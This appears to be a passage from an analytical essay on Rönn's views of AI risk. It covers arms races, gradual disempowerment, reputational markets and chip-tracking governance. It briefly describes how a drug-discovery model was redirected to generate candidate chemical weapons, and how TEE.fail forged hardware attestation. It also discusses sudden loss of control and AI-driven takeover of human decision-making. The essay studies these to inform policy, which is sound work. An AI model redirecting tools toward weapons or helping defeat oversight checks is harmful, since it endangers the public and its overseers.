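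Physicists' understanding of the atom led to one arms race, but Rönn expects AI to start many at once, in engineered pathogens and in fields nobody has thought of yet. In each, a security official in Washington or Beijing will argue for developing the weapon before the other side does.

Each additional race between states raises the chance of disaster. If one race has a 1% chance of ending in disaster each year, the chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With five such races at once, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, the same as for one race over a century. The 1% is close to an estimate Rönn cites for nuclear war, but the number of races is hypothetical. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody learns from near misses, though the superpowers did after the Cuban missile crisis.

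In his summary, Rönn goes further and imagines states racing to build a weapon certain to destroy all life, as the ultimate deterrent. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because a threat to kill everyone, including yourself, is hard to believe. The idea does have some basis in reality, though. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

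Rönn's most concrete evidence is a drug-discovery experiment. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a company changed a single sign in the code of an AI that searched for medicines, and that the AI then found 40,000 new chemical weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. The researchers normally penalised their model for proposing toxic molecules. For a conference on the misuse of science, they rewarded it for toxicity instead, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates that scored above their threshold.

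These molecules were computer predictions that nobody made or tested, so nobody knows how many would work as predicted. Some were already known chemical weapons. The study shows how easily someone can redirect a tool built to avoid harm. But a state that wants a weapon also has to manufacture, store and deliver it, and the experiment covered none of those steps.

The same gap between an idea and a working weapon limits the broader argument about meta technology. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent attacker. AI may therefore set off arms races more often than it lets one side win them, though a country may still start building weapons merely because it fears a breakthrough.

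### Gradual disempowerment

Rönn also described a route to catastrophe that involves no weapons. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that competition will push companies and countries to hand over first their labour and then their decisions to AI. Human chief executives, politicians and generals might keep their titles while AI advisers made the real choices. He argued that even a brutal dictatorship has to care a little about its people because it depends on their work. A regime or company that can turn money directly into computing power, and computing power into goods, no longer has that reason. He compared people in that future to rats in a big city, living on what trickles down in a place they neither control nor understand.

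Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the theory at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. People also have some direct control through votes and purchases, but that control weakens too as AI takes over the work. Like Rönn, they think people could lose control in this way without a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

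Rönn attributes the process mostly to competition among companies and states. Kulveit and colleagues also stress how a loss of human influence in one area spreads to other areas. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence lawmakers, and AI-made media could make the new arrangement seem normal. Voters would then be less able to object, and perhaps less inclined to.

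Oil states are a rough guide to what could happen if AI made governments less dependent on their citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue rely less on their citizens' taxes and work, and many of them are autocratic. Norway is not, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. So democratic institutions can survive even when a government loses some of its dependence on its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police, army and ministries, and AI might eventually replace them too.

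### Why Rönn thinks alignment is not enough

Rönn calls solving alignment a noble and necessary goal, but told The Jim Rutt Show that aligned AI might not succeed in the market. He argued that a chief executive choosing between an AI that maximises profit and one that serves human values will take the first, and that an army at war will take the AI that helps it win. He added that refusing to maximise profit is arguably illegal. This overstates the law, since American courts generally give directors wide latitude to decide what is good for a company, but investors still put pressure on companies to maximise profit.

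"Alignment" can mean that an AI does what its user wants or that it serves everyone. An AI that carries out a general's orders is aligned in the first sense, but may be a disaster for everyone else. Technical work can make an AI obedient, but it can't determine whom the AI obeys. Rönn therefore also wants "societal" alignment, in which global rules make it advantageous to use AI that serves everyone. Without such rules, he expects some countries to drop their own safety rules to attract AI companies, as tax havens attract businesses with low taxes.

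His evidence that buyers will choose for themselves is the study of self-driving cars. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total, who imagined cars that had to kill either their passengers or pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

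In another survey, people pictured themselves in the car with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each type. The median rating was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths. In the last survey, the median rating was 59 for cars without regulation and 21 for cars that the government required to minimise deaths.

Rönn's "three times less likely" is a fair rounding of either gap, since the ratios are about 2.6 and 2.8. But the figures are ratings of imaginary purchases, made when nobody could buy such a car. The result on regulation also complicates his argument. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a rule forcing cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths, because people would put off buying cars that are safer overall. Companies and armies could similarly resist global AI rules meant to restrain them.

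### Slow change or sudden loss of control

In the Clearer Thinking interview, published in September 2025, Greenberg asked Rönn whether he worried more about gradual disempowerment or about people suddenly losing control of a superintelligent AI. Rönn chose gradual disempowerment because he thought it more likely. He said that making models smarter seemed to require exponentially more computing power, which suggested slow progress. But he said he might change his mind, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could let an AI improve itself quickly.

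Newer evidence weakens Rönn's reason. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

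An intelligence explosion would take more than a doubling. Each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner, and AI researchers still need chips for their experiments. But Rönn assumed in his forecast that growth in computing power would determine the rate of progress, and AI's own contribution to research now also appears to matter a great deal at Anthropic.

That makes a sudden loss of control more plausible than it looked in September 2025, and gradual disempowerment is still at least as plausible as it was then. If companies and governments can replace people in five years instead of ten, voters will have about half as many elections in which to object.

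## Rönn's remedies, from reputation scores to tracking chips

Rönn thinks companies and states will hold back only if it is in their interest, so his remedies all try to change their incentives. In the last part of his summary, he takes his list of options from the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, whose *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) describes five ways natural selection can favour helping others. In each, the helper loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, and cooperation can spread only if *b*/*c* is large enough.

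| Mechanism | Why helping can pay | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | The recipient shares the helper's genes | *b*/*c* > 1/*r*, where *r* is how closely they are related |
| Direct reciprocity | The recipient may return the favour | *b*/*c* > 1/*w*, where *w* is the chance of another meeting |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others treat a helper better | *b*/*c* > 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation |
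| Network reciprocity | Helpers cluster together | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the number of neighbours |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups displace others | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members |

Rönn sets aside kin selection, direct reciprocity and network reciprocity because they work only among relatives, pairs and small groups. He keeps group selection, which he equates with a central power that punishes cheats, and indirect reciprocity, which he wants to build into the world economy as a reputation system.

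Rönn may be dismissing direct reciprocity too quickly. The leading AI companies interact repeatedly, so each could slow down for as long as the others do. Central power is also an odd fit for group selection. Nowak's version needs many competing groups, but a world government would have no competitors. It would get cooperation by punishing people, which is a different mechanism.

### Why not a world government?

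Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show that fishing quotas work because a state can fine or imprison fishermen who break them. Nobody can fine a powerful state, though. A world government could, but Rönn fears it might become a tyranny with no way out. A government whose only goal was to prevent extinction could achieve it and still make life miserable. He borrows Bostrom's example of a government that tries to prevent catastrophe by making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Bostrom was exploring a trade-off and did not recommend the tags.

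Rönn nevertheless wants some central rules. He has used his time and contacts to support the EU AI Act, a United Nations agreement on digital technology, and SB 1047, the California bill on safety tests, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. His favourite precedent is the European Union, whose members gave up some sovereignty in exchange for access to a large market. The United Nations never had anything comparable to offer, but an AI agreement might if only its members could buy advanced chips.

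Rutt suggested an alternative to a world government in which every country would let anyone inspect any site except a private home and publish what they found. If a country refused, all the others would cut off trade with it. Rönn loved the idea but expected states to take it less seriously over time, citing national security.

### How a reputational market would work

Rönn's decentralised alternative relies on how much companies need each other. He likes the example of a man who made a chicken sandwich from scratch, which took six months and $1,500. An advanced AI model would be far harder to build alone. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Rönn calls such a supplier a governance node if its refusal to cooperate could stop a dangerous project. Investors and skilled workers can be governance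 nodes too.

The nodes would need to know whom to refuse, and Rönn proposes a reputational market to inform them. In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on events such as elections, and the prices reflect how likely they think each outcome is. Rönn's version adapts futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and bet on how to reach them. Bettors would predict how much good or harm an organisation will do.

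Participants would first take a survey of what they value for its own sake. In one such survey, Greenberg found that 37% of more than 2,100 people rated personal agency as very important, while only 19% rated reducing global suffering that highly. Participants would then suggest several ways to measure each value, which would make cheating harder. For example, a company might get its workers to say they are healthy, but it would find it harder to fake their life expectancy.

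Next, participants would bet on an organisation's effects. Rönn invents an oil company, BigOil Inc., and supposes that the market expects it to emit 0.3 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2025 and cost people 1,053 years of healthy life. Each figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He gives a million tons of carbon a weight of 5% and a thousand healthy years a weight of 10%, and computes the score:

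0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.1203

The sum is correct, but 0.1203 is hard to interpret. These weights make a million tons of carbon as bad as losing 500 healthy years, and a survey of how much people care about nature and health doesn't establish that exchange rate. If the 5% and 10% only measure how much people care, the result depends on the units. Counting carbon in thousands of tons instead of millions raises the first term from 0.015 to 15, and health then barely affects the total.

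Both terms also measure harms, so a higher score is worse here, although Rönn's scheme punishes low scores. Because the score is a total, a large company could do worse than a small one that pollutes more per barrel. Rönn meant the example only as an illustration, and he could fix these problems. But someone would still have to make judgments that betting can't settle, such as how many tons of carbon equal a year of life.

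Finally, an organisation that does business with a low scorer would lose some of its own score. Rönn imagines a market forecast that "Irresponsible AI Inc." will enable a terrorist attack. TSMC stops selling it chips, because otherwise TSMC's score would fall and ASML might stop supplying TSMC. ASML wants to protect its own score because pension funds might otherwise withdraw the money it needs to develop new machines. Irresponsible AI then has to change its ways or lose to competitors that can still get chips.

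The link between ASML and the pension funds looks weak. ASML is profitable enough to buy back its own shares, so it can develop machines without new money from pension funds. A fund that sells its shares mostly passes them to another investor. ASML does have one advantage as a governance node: nobody else makes the most advanced lithography machines. It could refuse a customer without a rival taking the sale, whereas an AI company that pauses can't count on its rivals not taking its customers.

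### Rutt's objections

One of Rutt's objections when he interviewed Rönn in December 2024 was that a bet needs a clear result. He asked how anyone would prove that OpenAI's model had led to a terrorist attack. Rönn answered that police might find the attacker's chat log, and that good practice for settling such bets would have to develop over time.

That may work for ordinary crimes, but it can't work for the risks that worry Rönn most. Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that AI kills everyone, so nobody has a financial reason to make one. Bettors could also lose money for giving a useful warning. If suppliers cut off a company because bettors expect an attack, the attack may never happen. Hanson's solution to this kind of problem is a conditional bet, which could return everyone's money if the suppliers cut the company off.

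Many bets could be settled only with information from the company. Rönn would let participants vote on which disclosures matter most. The company would have a lower score until it made them, and the penalty would grow as the settlement date approached. Rutt suggested a second bet on whether the company would disclose enough to settle the first. If it didn't, the first bet would be void, but everyone could already have seen from the odds on the second that the company was hiding something. Rönn said his book described something similar.

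Rutt's most damaging objection concerns the combined score. Rönn hoped that competing reputational markets would converge, as bookmakers' odds do. Rutt replied that bookmakers' odds converge because bettors can profit from the differences. Suppose one bookmaker charges 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if Arsenal wins, and another charges 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if Arsenal doesn't. Anyone can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1, and such purchases push the bookmakers' odds together. But if two reputational markets use the same facts and differ only on how bad carbon is, no trade would bring their scores together. Rönn conceded the point and said people would have to trust the wisdom of the crowd to some degree.

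Rönn also agreed that someone has to care about the scores first, since OpenAI might care about its score only because Nvidia does, and Nvidia only because TSMC does. He suggests consumers and pension funds, and estimates that pension funds in rich countries hold $51 trillion in assets.

There has already been a modest test of whether suppliers respond to a bad score. In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute published safety grades for AI companies. The best was a C, and Meta got an F. Meta kept buying Nvidia's chips in enormous numbers. A letter grade from a campaigning institute is not a market price, but the test lacked what Rönn and Rutt identified as missing, a supplier or investor with a reason to act on the score.

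Pension funds have pushed companies to care about environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, but Rönn thinks most of these ratings are rubbish because companies can raise them with promises. He reports that different agencies' ratings of the same company have an average correlation of only 54%, compared with 94% to 96% for credit ratings. He also reports that Tesla scored below Shell. He blames arbitrary weights. One agency, for example, weights greenhouse gases 24 times as heavily as another.

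In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) also found an average correlation of 0.54, but they explain the disagreement differently. They attribute 56% of it to agencies measuring the same thing differently, 38% to what the agencies choose to include, and only 6% to weights. This explanation is more encouraging for Rönn than his own, because bets could help settle questions of measurement. The comparison with credit ratings is less encouraging, because credit agencies are all trying to predict whether a borrower will repay, and "good for the world" has no such simple test.

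### From reputation to chips

Rönn never thought reputational markets would be enough on their own. His summary also calls for "hardware locks" that stop chips from training large uncertified models. Chips are attractive to regulate because a data centre can't be copied by anyone the way software can. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that governments can restrict access to large computing clusters, which are easier to detect than data or algorithms.

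In the 2025 interview with Clearer Thinking, Rönn described chips that would reject a training run unless the developer could prove the resulting AI would be safe. Greenberg asked what the chips would check. Rönn admitted this was a tough problem, because it is almost impossible to know in advance what a large neural network will do. He would prefer narrow tools, such as programs that only play chess or predict how proteins fold. Greenberg asked whether that was realistic now that everyone was building general-purpose models, and Rönn said it was not.

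So his new company, Lucid Computing, started with the easier problem of locating the chips. Rönn, its co-founder, was chief executive at the time of the interview. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that the company has fifteen employees and closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026. The company keeps a registry of AI chips, checks their locations, rents out computing power and sells engineering services.

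Lucid's main product is the "AI Passport", a cryptographic receipt for work done on a chip. According to Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs*, the passport contains a digital fingerprint of the exact code and proof that the work ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. A regulator could use it to check that a company is running the model that was tested. The passport doesn't prove that the model is safe, and Lucid can't find a secret cluster whose chips were never in the registry.

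Rönn therefore has a financial interest in laws that require such checks. In his summary he also predicts a $270 billion market for technology that defends against AI risks, citing a report he co-wrote. He argued for governing AI through chips before Lucid existed, but the company may still affect which remedies he now recommends.

### What a location check can prove

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method of checking where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signature that only that chip can make. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly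 can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested.

The method is cheap. Transformer cites estimates of under $1 million for the software update and $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 servers, so the servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year. The method depends on smugglers being unable to copy a chip's secret key and answer the servers from somewhere closer.

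That is also a concern for Lucid's passports. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used under $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from trusted execution environments made by Intel and AMD. With those keys, they could forge proof of what a machine was running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a smuggler or dishonest data centre would have, so such systems probably need human inspectors too.

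American law doesn't require location checks yet. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion to China and other restricted destinations. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In June, six companies wrote in support of the bill, though several of them would probably profit from it. The chip industry's trade association opposed it and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but a congressman said Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

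In mid-November negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, and a final text was due in December. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, so the department might settle for periodic audits instead of location signals. Audits that aren't random give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

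### Would tracking slow the race?

Location checks don't address the race between American companies, because a chip in a reckless laboratory in California would pass. Tracking would help only indirectly, by making it harder for companies abroad to overtake a cautious American one, but American companies could use that protection to go faster instead.

Rönn told Greenberg that export controls are only a first step. The United States could refuse to sell chips to data centres in the Gulf unless their owners track the chips and show that nobody is using them to train an unlicensed superintelligence. The checks would then be ready when countries wanted a global agreement. Keen On America compares his plan with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI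 Development* (2025) describes related tools that could verify how a cluster is set up or limit how many chips can work together.

He doubts that China and the United States will reach such an agreement before they come close to a catastrophe. His model is the Cuban missile crisis, after which the superpowers set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. But he also warns in his summary that humanity can't afford to learn from even one existential catastrophe. A near miss would be enough only if both governments noticed it and survived. China would also have to trust the checks, and its officials have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure.

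Export controls may make the race worse. Rönn grants that China, cut off from the best American chips, is now racing to build its own supply chain. As China learns to make its own chips, it has less reason to negotiate. This undermines the hope in his summary that the two countries' dependence on each other will eventually lead them to develop advanced AI together.

Dependence did lead China and the United States to negotiate once. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. Within a month it had suspended them for a year, and the United States had suspended a rule extending its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The truce covered trade, not AI safety, but Rönn had predicted roughly this sequence of retaliation and bargaining.

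### Are chips still a governance node?

A supplier can refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Analysts also estimate that over a million Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. Rönn writes that no rogue actor can build a doomsday weapon without "the complicity of others", but a supplier can apparently help without knowing it. Such cases support his argument for tracking chips, though they also cast doubt on his claim that a few suppliers already hold a veto.

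The veto also disappears if China can make enough good chips of its own. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A training run that fully used Colossus 2 for one month would take about fourteen months at the Huawei site. Even if Huawei doubled the site's capacity every year, it would need almost four years to reach the present size of Colossus 2.

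But a country can use several sites at once, and running a model across them is easier than training one. A Center for AI Safety campaign page reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. By December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode).

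Western suppliers can therefore probably still limit the largest Chinese training runs, but they are losing control over whether China can use AI widely. This is awkward for Rönn because he thinks gradual disempowerment is the more likely danger, and it could happen with chips too weak for record-breaking training runs.

### A voluntary agreement in Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies instead on internal safety teams and outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to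 apply.

Because the companies made the same promises together, none of them falls behind by keeping them. One of the signatories, Nvidia, is a governance node. The promises are also much easier to keep than a promise to pause, since an audit costs very little compared with a data centre.

But the accord is voluntary and doesn't bind Chinese developers. Companies that hire their own auditors can also look for lenient ones, much as banks could shop around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If the auditors publish their findings, investors and suppliers will have some of the information Rönn's reputational market would need, but they will still need a reason to act on it. The accord doesn't oblige Nvidia, for example, to stop selling chips to a company that fails its audit.
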